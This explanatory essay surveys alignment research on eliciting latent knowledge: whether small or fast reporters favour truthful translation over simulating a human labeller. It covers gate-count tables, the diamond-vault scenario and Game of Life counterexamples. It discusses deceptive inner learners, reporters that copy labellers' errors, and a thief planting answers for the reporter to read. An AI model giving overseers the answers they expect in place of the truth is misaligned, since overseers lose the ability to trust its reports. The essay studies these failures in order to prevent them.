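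However, the restriction can greatly increase the number of gates needed. The million-sensor question takes about 3 million gates in an ordinary circuit but about a trillion in a tree, because the tree has to recompute each intermediate result every time it is used. Lucassen also expected such trees to handle new cases poorly.

He tried another approach that makes the inner search visible. A model either answers the question directly or outputs a learning program, which has the same choice, until some program gives an answer. The penalty for running time applies to that last program. But if the model already knows the question when it writes the program, it can take as long as it needs to work out the answer, then write a program that prints it in almost no time. If the model doesn't know the question, it has little basis for designing a useful program.

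The December review proposes estimating the last program's running time by subtraction. Suppose a model spends a million steps on a question, and its last program, the policy it settles on, takes only 1,000 of them. An ordinary penalty on running time puts little pressure on that policy, since halving the policy's steps saves only 0.05% of the total. The review therefore suggests training a copy of the model to stop just before it starts running that policy, then subtracting the copy's running time from the original's. The penalty applies only to the difference, about 1,000 steps. If the model finds its answer without any inner search, the method reduces to an ordinary speed penalty.

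Trainers find the right stopping point by binary search, with an extra training run at each step. In this example, that means up to about 11 extra runs per question every time they compute the penalty, which by the review's own account is too much computation to compete with ordinary training. The method also assumes that the inner search tries one candidate at a time. If the model alternates between several candidates, the final policy doesn't start at any single moment. Similar problems arise if the model has a random element or if its search changes course when the time limit changes.

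The review also raises a more general doubt. If a speed preference applied to every inner search and found the fastest solutions, it would in effect find minimal circuits efficiently, which would threaten cryptography. A claimed complete solution to the forwarding problem therefore risks proving too much, although a method that finds nearly minimal circuits on ordinary tasks might avoid this objection.

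### When the task is to predict a person's answers

A human simulator doesn't need the reasoning that Christiano's argument removes. It matches the labels by computing what the labeller would say, without considering whether matching them serves some further purpose. Even a complete proof that minimal circuits contain no daemons of their own would therefore not settle whether the smallest question answerer simulates the questioner. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* acknowledges a version of this point, that a non-deceptive agent may still pursue the simplest objective that fits its training, and that this objective may fail on new cases. Saying what the guard would say is an objective of this kind.

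The labeller is also an upstream agent, so a simulator is only as trustworthy as the person it simulates. If a night guard labels the practice episodes honestly but plans to cover for an accomplice later, a simulator accurate enough to capture that plan will also cover for the accomplice. A circuit that predicts the guard's final answer without tracking how long she had to think could repeat the thinking-time failure, but only if she behaves differently when she has more time.

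Hubinger's reduction also applies to question answering, because the proof works for any property. We can replace "deceptive" with "gives the labeller's answer when the labeller is wrong and the predictor's state holds the truth". Suppose the tasks are to answer questions about many buildings, each with its own guard and labelled examples, and the smallest circuit for all the tasks learns a reporter from the examples. If it learns a human simulator in one building, then there is a single question-answering task whose smallest circuit simulates the questioner in that building.

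If both reporters fit the examples, then on Christiano's figures an inner learner that prefers short descriptions would choose the one that works out what the guard would say, even if the circuit containing the learner is as small as possible. An inner learner that prefers small circuits would choose the other reporter only if translating the predictor's state takes fewer gates than working out what the guard would say.

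## Why might the fastest question answerer have no use for a model of the questioner?

In 2021 Christiano suggested applying the preference for small circuits to the reporter alone. Developers would first train a predictor in the usual way and then freeze it. The reporter would take a question and all of the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes while forecasting, and output an answer. Among the reporter circuits that answer the training questions well, the developers would choose the smallest. Christiano called the idea "kind of silly" but thought it was probably worth exploring.

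Only the reporter's gates count when comparing candidate reporters. The predictor may be enormous, but every candidate reads the same frozen predictor, so its size gives none of them an advantage.

Christiano had two kinds of predictor in mind. One runs a low-level model of physics. If someone asks whether there is a cat in the room, the reporter needs a cat detector that works on physical states instead of pixels. The other takes statements from an opaque "intuition module" and draws logical conclusions from them in an internal language. Its reporter has to translate the intermediate conclusions into English.

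Christiano said that training could reward matching people's answers or compare pairs of answers, and that both methods work only for questions people can judge, at least in hindsight.

### When translating is cheaper than simulating

Let T be the number of gates needed to translate the predictor's state into a true answer, and S the number needed to work out what a person would answer. If both reporters meet the accuracy threshold, the smallest-reporter rule prefers the truthful one only when

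T < S

A third quantity, R, is the computation needed to copy a person's answer that the predictor has already worked out, and it could be far smaller than the other two. The inequality assumes that the predictor has no such answer to copy.

S may be large because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, a human simulator has to carry out inference in the person's whole model of the world to answer even one simple question. To answer a question about the diamond, a direct translator could just look up the few parts of the predictor's state that concern it.

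Christiano expects T to be small because the predictor has to read its own state. Suppose the deducing predictor has stored, in its internal language, that the side door opened and that the alarm is off whenever the side door is open. To conclude that the alarm is off, some part of the predictor must recognise both statements and combine them. So there is some fast way of reading the internal language, and a reporter could perhaps use something similar.

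Christiano also listed reasons why the reporter's job differs from the predictor's. Training adjusts the part of the predictor that writes the statements together with the part that reads them, so the two are in effect fitted to each other. The reporter has to read a state that wasn't arranged for it. He considered this a small issue.

Christiano thought the difference between what selection penalises in the predictor and what it penalises in the reporter might matter more. The predictor may use a lot of weight sharing and be fairly slow at reading its own state. Suppose it has stored 1,000 statements and reads each with the same 5,000-gate component. It stores the component's parameters only once, but applying them to every statement takes 5 million gates. A reporter that has to search all the statements in the same way has all 5 million gates counted against it. Christiano said it was totally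 unclear what design for the reporter could work.

Reading a statement well enough to reason with it also takes fewer gates than translating it into English. The predictor can detect that "the side door is open" appears in both stored statements by checking that two code words match. For 20-bit code words this takes 79 gates, three to compare each pair of bits and 19 to combine the results. The reporter has to map the code word to the English phrase "side door". If the internal language has 50,000 code words with no pattern linking them to English, the dictionary alone takes tens of thousands of gates.

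The physics model supports the argument even less. It uses its state to predict how matter will move and what light will reach the camera, and neither task requires distinguishing a cat from a cushion. There may be a way to detect cats from physical states with little compute, but the model's success at prediction doesn't prove it.

Whether a translator is smaller than the simulator also depends on how many kinds of question it must answer. Suppose each kind needs its own 10,000-gate translation routine, while the guard's reasoning takes a billion gates and serves every question. A translator for 100 kinds of question then has a million gates and is a thousand times smaller than the simulator. At 100,000 kinds the two are the same size, and beyond that the simulator is smaller (unless the routines share parts, as they probably would). The translator stays faster however many kinds there are,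 because a program can run only the routine it needs, which takes about 10,000 steps, while the simulator takes a billion. The fastest answerer could therefore be a translator even if the smallest circuit were a simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one fixed question, which would keep the translator smaller as well.

### Hard-coding how people answer

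Christiano thought his reporter would never reuse a model of a person, because it would be faster to hard-code all the facts about how people answer questions. This is reassuring if the facts concern language, such as what people call a cat or what counts as "on the pedestal", because a truthful answerer needs those. But a circuit can just as easily hard-code the dazzled guard's habit of saying "yes" in sunlight, which is also a fact about how people answer, as the translator with an extra rule for sunlight does.

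Suppose the predictor's state contains one bit for whether the object on the pedestal is made of carbon and another for whether its atoms form the diamond lattice. Graphite is also carbon, and silicon has the same lattice, so a translator needs both bits to identify diamond. One AND gate combines them, so the gate count T is 1.

Suppose also that the guard looks for three signs in the footage (the right outline, a glitter and a shadow) and concludes that the diamond is there if she sees at least two. Even if we favour the simulator by assuming that the predictor's state already contains a bit for each sign, computing her answer takes four gates. An AND gate and an OR gate each take outline and glitter as inputs, a second AND gate combines the OR gate's output with shadow, and a second OR gate combines the outputs of the two AND gates.

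In the first case, every label is correct. The training episodes include graphite and silicon decoys, and the guard recognizes all of them as decoys. Both designs match every label, but the translator uses one gate while the other design uses four.

In the second case, sunlight misleads the guard as usual, so she wrongly answers "yes" in 1% of episodes. The predictor's state has a bit for sunlight on the lens. Adding an OR gate that reads this bit makes either design match her labels.

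| Reporter | Gates | Match with correct labels | Match with dazzled guard's labels | Photograph over the lens at night | Theft in plain view, in sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon and lattice | 1 | 100% | 99% | No | No |
| Carbon and lattice, or sunlight | 2 | 99% | 100% | No | Yes |
| Two of three signs | 4 | 100% | 99% | Yes | No |
| Two of three signs, or sunlight | 5 | 99% | 100% | Yes | Yes |

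The true answer in the last two columns is "no". If the labels are correct and the threshold is 100%, the one-gate truthful circuit wins. If the guard is dazzled and the threshold is 100%, the truthful circuit fails and the two-gate circuit beats the five-gate one. At a threshold of 99%, the truthful circuit wins again.

The two-gate circuit contains no model of a person, but it still copies the guard's mistake through a wire from the sunlight bit to an OR gate. So proving that the smallest reporter contains no simulated person wouldn't show that its answers are true.

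Copying of this kind may do less damage than simulation, though. A hard-coded exception reproduces only a mistake in the labels, whereas the circuits that use the guard's signs also give the wrong answer on the photograph trick, which never appeared in training.

How many kinds of mistake it takes to make the simulator smaller depends on the gate counts. Suppose T is a million gates, S is a billion, and each exception takes 1,000 gates. A translator with k exceptions is then smaller than the simulator as long as

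1,000,000 + 1,000k < 1,000,000,000

which allows up to 998,999 exceptions. If the threshold tolerates some mismatches, the translator can also leave out the exceptions for the rarest mistakes. On these numbers a fast reporter would hard-code her errors long before it paid to simulate her.

S should be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that gives the person's answers on the training questions, which may be far fewer than it takes to run her reasoning. If, in the first case, the diamond was present in exactly those training episodes with both outline and glitter, then "outline and glitter" would match every label with one gate, the same number as the translator. It would also answer "yes" for the photograph. Comparing translation with a full simulation of a mind makes the truthful reporter look safer than it is.

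Even then, T < S rules out only reporters that give the person's answers. Christiano acknowledged that a reporter might work in some other way that is faster than the intended translation. One example is a table of memorised labels.

### The cost of refusing to share

Christiano expects the proposal to fail mainly because it gives up on sharing parameters between the reporter and the predictor's model of people. When a commenter summarised the aim as finding a reporter too simple to be deceptive, Christiano replied that he was mostly worried about this sharing, which could make the reporter's answers go wrong in the way a person's would. He said one could call that deception, but he thought it was a somewhat simpler phenomenon.

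Counting gates removes the reward for dangerous sharing, because reusing the description of the guard's reasoning saves no gates. It also removes the reward for useful sharing, in which a truthful reporter takes its rules of language from the people in the predictor. Storing those rules twice is wasteful, and ordinary training tends to cut such waste. Christiano thought a method that depended on resisting this pressure would be extremely unstable, because developers who allowed the sharing could build the same system more cheaply.

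The saving may be tiny. In his illustration with a trillion-bit world model, the translator takes 9,000 more bits than the simulator, less than one part in a hundred million. That difference would not put any developer at a competitive disadvantage. The worry about stability is more convincing, since even a slight preference can decide between two reporters that score equally well in training.

Developers could try to prevent the sharing by withholding information about people from the predictor. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano accepts that a predictor without this information would have no human model to reuse. But he thinks some of it will inevitably leak. For example, everyday objects reflect which concepts come naturally to the people who made them. A reporter could use the leaked information to predict how people answer, and might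 end up somewhere between honest answering and imitation. It could also infer how the labellers see the world from the training answers alone. Christiano is uneasy, too, about safety that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

Testing for such leaks is also difficult. Developers might train a second system to extract facts about people from the predictor, and train the predictor until the second system fails. But the second system could learn those facts without getting them from the predictor. If the developers limited the second system's learning to prevent this, the predictor might learn to store the facts in a form that the second system couldn't extract.

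### Sharing without copying the mistakes

Christiano considered three ways to let a truthful answerer benefit from a model of people without inheriting their errors. He drew each as a small diagram, where H is the model of people and f⁺ is the truthful answerer.

In the arrangement H ← L → f⁺, the system builds a common component L, such as the meanings of words or what a cat is, and uses it both to model people (H) and to answer truthfully (f⁺). Christiano found this the most intuitive approach because training could well produce the arrangement automatically, so developers might not need to design it.

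But there may be no such component if the system models people neuron by neuron, the case Hubinger also raised. Even if there is one, nobody knows how to estimate how hard it is to learn. Developers would also have to reward this kind of sharing without rewarding the kind the simulator uses. Christiano thought this second problem was more tractable and that a penalty on computation might help.

In the arrangement H → f? ← f⁺, the system uses f? to check the model of people (H) and the truthful answerer (f⁺) against each other. The procedure based on this idea saves bits by accepting only world models in which the translator and the simulator agree. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano says that the saving can at best offset the bits the translator takes, so the method can make the two equally easy to learn but can't favour the truthful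 one.

His biggest concern was that training improves a system gradually, but the saving may appear only at the end. Suppose a system studies brain scans for a long time before it learns to answer questions as people do. To recover the bits it used on the scans, it would have to consider all the other ways the scans could have looked and find how few lead to correct use of language. But a partly specified brain gives no answers to check, so the system must fill in a whole scan before it can test it.

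Gradual training could also defeat the check by making the modelled world so simple that every question has a simple answer, which would make the translator and the simulator agree. Christiano's solution was to hold the truthful answerer constant whenever training adjusts the system to improve agreement. He was uneasy about this because he knew of no equivalent solution for the idealised search over programs that his bit counts rely on.

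In the H → f⁺ case, the system extracts the truthful answerer (f⁺) from the model of people (H), or builds it from pieces of that model. Christiano connected this with imitative generalisation, in which a network learns only a model of the world, and people's sense of what is plausible guides the choice among possible translations into human concepts. Developers would then collect a richer set of human answers and use them to build the truthful answerer on top of the model.

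He didn't see how to make this work on its own and planned to combine it with the other two. Part of the difficulty is that whatever the network learns has to be in a form people can use. Christiano and colleagues imagine that a search for the most helpful instructions to give a person might find only "Run this physics simulation, it's great". Following that instruction could produce good forecasts without helping the person understand what the simulation shows. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano says he has come to think that imitative generalisation will sometimes need neural networks to translate between the model's internal language and human language. Those networks could learn to predict what people would say, which is the problem the method was supposed to avoid.

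By December 2021, Christiano and colleagues no longer treated reuse of the predictor's model of people as the central problem. Even without reuse, a reporter can model people on its own, and that may still be simpler than translating honestly. They were also sceptical that sharing between the predictor and the reporter could help, and expected that attempts to exploit it would amount to "treading water". One such attempt uses the reporter to shorten the description of the predictor. The human simulator is simpler than the translator and shortens the description of the people in the predictor just as well, so the translator has to offset its extra complexity by shortening the description of the rest of the predictor's world.

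## What if the network underneath already predicts people?

The truthful reporter is the smallest only if T is less than S and also less than R, the number of gates needed to copy a person's answer from the predictor. R can be almost zero. If one bit of the predictor's state records whether the guard will log the diamond as safe, a reporter that answers only that question can connect that bit to its output without any gates.

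Christiano called this the biggest problem with his proposal. A circuit could copy any answers in the predictor's state that score well in training, or useful pieces of them, even if the answers aren't the guard's.

### How the answers could get there

He thought of four routes. In the simplest, people in the modelled world happen to be thinking about how to answer such questions in a way that satisfies the labellers. The predictor forecasts what those people do, so it computes their answers along the way.

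Someone might also put answers there on purpose. A thief who knows how the developers choose the reporter could pin a list of correct answers to the training questions on a noticeboard in the camera's view, and keep it up to date. A reporter that copies the noticeboard uses very few gates and answers every training question correctly. On the night of the theft, the thief could change the list so that the reporter gives false answers.

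On the third route, the predictor computes only parts of the answers. For example, the guard's rule of two signs out of three takes four gates. If the predictor has already combined outline and glitter with an AND gate and an OR gate while forecasting where she will look, the reporter needs only the other two gates.

The modelled world may also contain other question-answering systems. The predictor might forecast their answers by computing whichever ones score best in training, and the reporter could copy those answers. Christiano said it was totally unclear whether this would take less computation than answering as intended.

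He didn't know whether any of these was likely, but he thought it was a bad idea to rely on the predictor never computing something inconvenient, and he expected the proposal to fail in the worst case. I think the first route is more than a remote possibility. A predictor trained on human writing mainly forecasts what people will say, so it could end up containing their answers without any coincidence.

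### Questions the predictor can't prepare for

The predictor runs before anyone asks the reporter a question, so to have the answer ready, it would need to prepare for every question that might come up. That seems like a serious obstacle to copying.

Christiano thought the predictor could often describe a large part of its state in ordinary language, and the reporter could then answer questions by simple reading comprehension. A thousand sentences such as "The side door is locked" might cover most of what the guard would ever ask. Finding the right sentence could take far fewer gates than working out from the positions of atoms whether the door is locked.

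Another possibility was to make high-scoring answers harder to prepare in advance by letting human judges consult AI assistants as large as the predictor (an arrangement called amplification). Christiano offered this only as a "maybe", and only for some questions. If most questions are easy to judge, preparing answers to those can still be the way to pass a threshold of, say, 95% with the least computation.

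Christiano and colleagues later gave a more general reason for doubting that checks can rule out bad reporters. They suspect that there is always some way to pass the checks without telling the truth, since otherwise the checks would determine the truth without any preference for simple or fast reporters. Passing may not require much computation either. Suppose the guard's model of the world has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹²N. A model of size 2N might be enough to expose many of her mistakes, and a dishonest reporter could use it to anticipate where her answers would look inconsistent, without running anything as large as the predictor. They add that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some check may yet give the truthful reporter a large advantage.

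### Reading closer to the source

Suppose an attacker sees a cat in the room and writes "There is a cat in the room" for the reporter to find. The predictor has to infer that there is a cat before it can predict that sentence, so developers could prefer reporters that read earlier activations, which have shorter computational histories. Christiano wanted to pursue this response more than his others, although he thought the whole approach was probably doomed.

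Christiano and colleagues worked out a version of it. The reporter chooses which activations to read, and its penalty is the computation the predictor needed to produce them plus the reporter's own computation. If only the predictor's computation counted, the reporter could read just the earliest activations and rederive everything else without further penalty.

Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order. At minute 10 a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and at minute 50 the screen rips. A direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the predictor has reached minute 10. A human simulator has to wait until minute 50, because the guard's answer depends on whether the footage reveals the theft.

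The thief can reverse this preference, however, by making the guard's belief predictable before the theft is. Suppose he takes over the camera at minute 5, so that it will always show the diamond, and will carry out the theft at minute 10 only if nobody can detect it. At minute 5 the predictor can't yet predict whether he will steal the diamond, but it can already predict that the guard will believe it is safe. A reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that the guard will think so. It would answer "yes" at minute 5, five minutes of computation ahead of the translator. If that shortcut ever saves time on the training questions without reducing accuracy, the penalty favours it.

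### Charging for the whole history

The most natural way to favour early activations is to penalise the reporter for every step that contributed to its answer, including the steps inside the predictor. One formulation in the report by Christiano and colleagues does this by giving the reporter only the random numbers that determine the predictor's state. The reporter has to compute anything else it needs, and those steps add to its penalty.

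Suppose the predictor uses 1 billion gates to work out what is in the vault and another billion to forecast the guard's log entry. Translation takes 1 million gates, and copying the entry takes 100.

| Reporter | Own gates | Gates in the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the log entry | 100 | 2,000,000,100 |
| Translates the predictor's state | 1 million | 1.001 billion |
| Builds its own fast model of the vault, then translates | 51 million | 51 million |

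If only the reporter's own gates count, copying takes one ten-thousandth as many gates as translation. If the predictor's computation behind the answer also counts, translation takes less computation than copying, because the copied entry depends on everything the predictor did to forecast the guard. But this way of counting also adds to the total for any reporter that uses the predictor. Ordinary training favours predictors with short descriptions, which may compute slowly, and a reporter can use less computation than both designs by replacing the predictor with a model built for speed.

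The replacement in the table takes 50 million gates and gets the training questions right. Like the program that checks only neighbouring spheres for collisions, it may have saved gates by leaving out events that never happened in training. If a thief then uses a new method, the predictor's state may reveal the theft while the reporter's own model misses it, so the reporter would answer wrongly even though it translates its own model accurately.

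Christiano had set this approach aside for a while because of the incentive to recompute everything, and because giving up so much parameter sharing seemed unnatural.

### A circuit that states all its beliefs

He also considered a design without a separate reporter. A circuit C takes the predictor's input and outputs a whole set of beliefs about the situation, rather than the answer to one question. The beliefs have to be consistent with one another, even where people can't tell which of them are true. C's beliefs about the coming footage have to match the predictor's forecast. C also shares almost no weights, so its size and description length are effectively the same.

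Developers would then choose the circuit with the best balance of size and usefulness, or compare the best circuits at every size. Christiano said he was confused about how this step would work. He hoped for a circuit that follows the predictor's computation and translates its state into ordinary language.

To see whether C would copy instead, he imagined that the predictor's model of the world contains a slip of paper on which somebody has written answers. The answers are reasonable, but perhaps only because they suit the training questions.

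The slip may have no effect on the footage, and the predictor may model it only because it applies the same rules to everything in the room. In that case, the smallest C leaves the slip out. If C needs the answers written on the slip, it can do the writer's computation directly, without using gates to model the writer, the pen and the paper.

If somebody reads the slip and acts on it, C can't ignore it. If the slip already includes the correct footage, C can again discard it and do the computation itself. Otherwise C's beliefs have to include both what the slip says and what happened because of it. Suppose the slip says the diamond is safe. The owner reads it and sends the night guard home, and a second camera later shows a thief carrying the diamond through the unguarded door. C's beliefs about the footage have to include the thief, which contradicts a belief that the diamond never left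 its pedestal.

That argument removes the advantage of copying, but it does not rule out false beliefs. If the writer's answers came from a photograph over the lens, C can make the same inference itself and state the same false belief, so T still has to be smaller than S. A contradiction also appears only if the false belief conflicts with something in the footage or with other beliefs that people can check against it, and a careful thief would try to leave no such conflict.

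Christiano wrote that probably nothing like this could work. But he counted it as one of two live proposals for fulfilling the hope behind minimal circuits, and he expected further work to produce either a working method or a clearer counterexample.

### Matching the person's network to the AI's

The other remaining proposal again penalizes computation over a whole history, but tries to keep the reporter tied to the original predictor. It starts from facts a person is confident about, such as that dogs bark at cats. Developers search for a correspondence between parts of the predictor's model and concepts such as dogs, cats and barking, together with a justification that the person's facts hold under that correspondence. A justification might involve sampling situations that contain a dog and a cat and checking for barking. Developers prefer the correspondence whose justifications take the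 least computation, however long its description is.

Christiano then made this more precise by assuming, as in the vault example, that the person and the AI each reason with a Bayes net.

1. For each variable v in the person's network, choose a group N(v) of variables in the AI's network and a function f_v that computes v from them. For the footage, which both networks contain, the function must leave the value unchanged.

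2. For each v, choose an explanation E(v), a set of the AI's variables. It must include N(v), and also N(u) for every parent u of v, meaning every variable with an arrow leading to v.

3. Run only the part of the AI's network in E(v). If a variable has a parent outside the set, draw its value at random. Sample the others from the AI's own probabilities. Translate the results with the functions and record how often v takes each value, given the values of its parents. These frequencies must equal the person's probabilities exactly.

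4. Among all the choices that pass, take the one with the lowest total cost:

Σ_v [ cost(f_v) + Σ cost(n) ], where the inner sum covers every variable n in E(v)

Here cost(n) is the computation needed to sample n. Christiano thought the functions might also have to agree with some labelled answers, but he wasn't sure.

A five-variable network shows how this penalises copying. Suppose that in the AI's network, whether the vault door is unlocked affects the physical state of the pedestal. The pedestal's state affects both the footage and what a night guard sees when she inspects the pedestal up close, and her inspection determines what she writes in a note. The person's network has three variables, in a chain from door to diamond to footage.

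Sampling the door takes 1 step, the pedestal 10, the inspection 1,000, the note 1 and the footage 50. The guard's inspections are always right in this network, so her note always agrees with the pedestal. When the pedestal is empty, the camera still shows a diamond one time in ten. The person knows this, and the two networks agree on all the probabilities.

The diamond can now correspond to the pedestal or to the note. Translating the state of the pedestal into "diamond" or "no diamond" takes 200 steps, while copying the note takes one. A function could also read the pedestal and carry out the guard's inspection itself, which takes 1,001 steps including the note. In all three cases, the functions for the door and the footage take one step each.

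| How the diamond is defined | Explain the door | Explain the diamond | Explain the footage | Functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the pedestal's state | 1 | 11 | 60 | 202 | 274 |
| Redo the guard's inspection | 1 | 11 | 60 | 1,003 | 1,075 |
| Copy the guard's note | 1 | 1,012 | 1,061 | 3 | 2,077 |

The translator's explanation of the diamond needs only the door and the pedestal. If the diamond is defined by the note, the explanation has to reproduce the door's effect on the note, which passes through the pedestal and the inspection. Without the inspection, the note is drawn at random and no longer depends on the door, so the check fails. The same is true of the footage, so the copyist saves 199 steps on the function, but its explanations have to include the 1,000-step inspection twice.

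Making the guard faster doesn't help the copyist. If her inspection took x steps, the total would be 77 + 2x for copying and 75 + x for redoing her work, which is always less. Christiano claims more generally that reading an answer from an embedded person adds more to the total than performing her computation in the function, because the explanation has to include all of that computation either way.

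A reporter that relies only on the footage would say the diamond is there whenever the camera shows one, so it would never report an empty pedestal behind normal footage. The person expects that to happen one time in ten, so this reporter fails the check. A more elaborate simulator might get the frequencies right, but it would have to run the person's inference, which takes computation on top of the process that generates the footage, and every explanation has to include that process. Christiano thought the failed check was a better reason for the simulator to lose than the extra computation, since the computational reason might disappear in a later version.

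A reporter with its own fast model of the vault also does badly, because its explanation has to cover two models of the vault. The footage from its own model still has to correspond to the predictor's footage, so the explanation has to include everything in the predictor's network that leads up to that footage.

### Where the matching breaks down

The example works partly because the person's probabilities match the predictor's exactly. If the person thought the camera failed 10% of the time and the predictor used 9.7%, no correspondence would pass the check, not even one that simulated the whole predictor. Real people's beliefs are always a little off, so the check has to allow some error, and Christiano had no rule for how much error to allow an explanation that needs less computation.

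He also doubted the random draws. Drawing each variable at its usual frequency would be easy, but he thought most of what matters is in the correlations between variables. If an explanation may assume a correlation, the copyist can assume that the guard's note always agrees with the pedestal. In the example, this removes the inspection from both explanations and cuts the copyist's total from 2,077 steps to 77, below the translator's 274.

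Overlap between explanations causes trouble whether or not it is penalized. Suppose the footage also shows whether the guard raises the alarm, which depends on her note. Every design now has to include her inspection to explain the footage. If each variable counts only once, copying takes 1,065 steps and translating takes 1,264, so copying is favored. If variables count again in each explanation, translating takes 1,275 steps and copying still takes 2,077. Christiano therefore wanted to penalize overlap. But the intended correspondence also overlaps a lot, since many of a person's concepts depend on the same physical facts, and he feared the penalty would push the search towards some other correspondence that avoided overlap.

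He also saw a difficulty with uniformity, both in the model and in the functions. A physics model applies one rule at every point in space, and it isn't obvious how to count the computation used by a function that does the same. He was still nervous about reporters that recompute everything, although he hoped that doing the work twice would take enough extra computation to rule them out. He acknowledged that the method assumes far more structure than an AI's model is likely to have.

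Even so, the formal version made him significantly more optimistic that something like it would work, though he still thought it less likely than not. He credited three features: it penalises almost nothing but computation, it keeps the correspondences for different concepts from sharing much computation, and it makes the system explain correlations. He would next have looked for cases where these features aren't enough, such as one where it really does take less computation to generate the footage and then reason about it as the person would.

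Christiano also sketched a looser version that doesn't require the AI's model to be a Bayes net. Developers would train a reporter on many questions about hidden facts, and minimise the sum of its errors and the computation needed to verify that its answers are consistent. Probabilities would no longer have to match exactly. It is still unclear what it means to verify consistency, and he regarded that as a basic philosophical problem for both versions.

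### What became of the explanations

By December 2021, Christiano and colleagues had set aside the embedded person but kept the idea that a reporter should come with an explanation. In their version, the search is over pairs of a reporter and a reason why its answers fit together.

Suppose a person expects a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11 as well. The crudest way to explain why a reporter's answers match this expectation is to run the whole system on many inputs and observe that they do. If the reporter is a translator, a much shorter explanation might be that one neuron represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a strong connection links them. The explanation for a human simulator is more roundabout, because the predictor's rules produce regular footage and the simulator then searches for a story about diamonds that would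 account for it. A preference for short explanations might therefore favour the translator.

They also suggested comparing how likely such a reason would be for a reporter that matched the person's concepts to the right parts of reality and for a random reporter. A simulator that looks for consistent stories would give consistent answers either way, so its consistency would be weak evidence of a correct match. This was probably the approach that excited them most, but they called it "pretty vague" and did not define a reason. They were also unsure how to state a consistency requirement that tolerates human error without becoming trivial, which was the first problem on Christiano's list.

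The preference for early activations remained as practical advice. If they had to protect a real system at short notice, they would train many reporters under different penalties, including a penalty on computation that starts from the predictor's random numbers, and distrust any plan if even one reporter described tampering. A reporter that learned to copy an embedded guard would then do little harm as long as another had learned to translate.

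Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for solutions and found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

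## Does truthful answering become cheaper or dearer than simulation as models grow?

Comparing a translator of a million gates with a simulator of a billion assumes a predictor of fixed size. Developers keep building larger predictors, while the people who label the episodes change much more slowly. The simulator's gate count, S, depends mainly on the person it simulates, so it may hardly rise as predictors grow. The translator's gate count, T, may rise with each layer of detail between the predictor's state and words like "diamond". A preference for small or fast reporters could then favour truthful answers when the predictor is small but imitation when it is large.

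### What the translator needs and the simulator doesn't

In Christiano's formula for a person's answer, she rules out every history that conflicts with her observations ω, then applies the function Answer to what remains. His formula for the truthful answer does the same with the predictor's histories and converts the result into her terms at the end:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

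Here s′ is a possible history as the predictor represents it, perhaps as the movements of particles. P′ gives the predictor's probabilities, and O′(s′) is the footage that s′ would produce. The function c converts the predictor's histories into hers, for example by grouping particles into objects.

A human simulator converts histories indirectly. It takes the footage that s′ would produce and infers which of her own histories would explain it:

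c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

If somebody in s′ has hacked the camera to show a cat when the room is empty, c gives "the camera is showing a false picture", and c\* gives "there is a cat in the room".

Both designs need the predictor and Answer. Beyond these, the translator needs c, and the simulator needs the person's own world model (her P and O). Christiano suspected that c takes more bits to specify, because anyone who has the predictor and c can derive most of her world model. They could sample many of the predictor's histories, convert each one with c, and record how often each result occurs. If K(x | y) is the number of bits needed to describe x to someone who already has y, then, roughly,

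K(her model | predictor) ≤ K(c | predictor) + K(her disagreements with the predictor)

The last term covers beliefs such as a 10% camera failure rate when the predictor uses 9.7%. If that term is small, the simulator's description can't be much longer than the translator's and may be far shorter. The argument works only if the reporter can reuse the predictor's parameters. It also applies only to description length, since deriving her model this way would take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano wasn't very confident in the comparison and thought c might turn out to be simple once it had to satisfy some further consistency conditions.

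### Why a more detailed predictor needs a longer dictionary

Christiano and colleagues considered directly penalising the reporter's complexity, for example with weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero. This initially seems promising because the simulator has to encode all the guard's concepts and how they relate, whereas the translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor's state.

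Their counterexample enlarges the predictor but keeps the guard the same. The simulator's description stays the same length, because it depends only on her. The translator's description gets longer if the predictor moves further from her concepts, for instance by modelling the room first as rigid bodies, then as molecules, atoms and fields. They admit that this example is unrealistic and can't go on forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they see no obvious upper limit on the translator's length, even if it answers only one narrow kind of question.

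They make the point precise with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing totals with a short list of objects. One, called D, has a size of 5 and moves diagonally.

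To report whether a D is at some location, a translator needs the exact pattern of cells in a D and has to compare it with the cells there. The simulator needs only D's size, its movement and how often it appears. If a D had 5 million cells instead of 5, the translator would have to store and check a million times as many cells, but "moves diagonally" would take no more bits to write down.

The argument about running time also depends on Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people's observations become coarser in step with the size of objects, so the simulator's work grows more slowly than the number of cells. If people kept counting in blocks of the same size, a larger D would spread over more blocks and the simulator would have more totals to explain. The example shows that T can overtake S, but whether it does depends on how much people observe.

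Developers could try to turn the translator's length into an advantage. A translator works only with predictors that store facts where it expects them, whereas a simulator needs only the footage and works with any predictor that forecasts footage in the same format. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The translator's parameters would then serve two purposes, answering questions and describing much of the predictor's structure.

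A simulator can avoid this penalty by including a description of the intended predictor. Before each answer, it checks one random detail of the predictor and outputs nonsense if the detail doesn't match the description, so it works only with that predictor. The check adds little length when the predictor has a short description, as a physics model with a few repeated rules may. Such a predictor can still have so many variables that the translator is longer than the predictor.

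### Reusing the predictor's inference

A penalty on running time has a similar counterexample. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to look at many of them to answer almost any question, which could take longer than reasoning through the guard's whole model.

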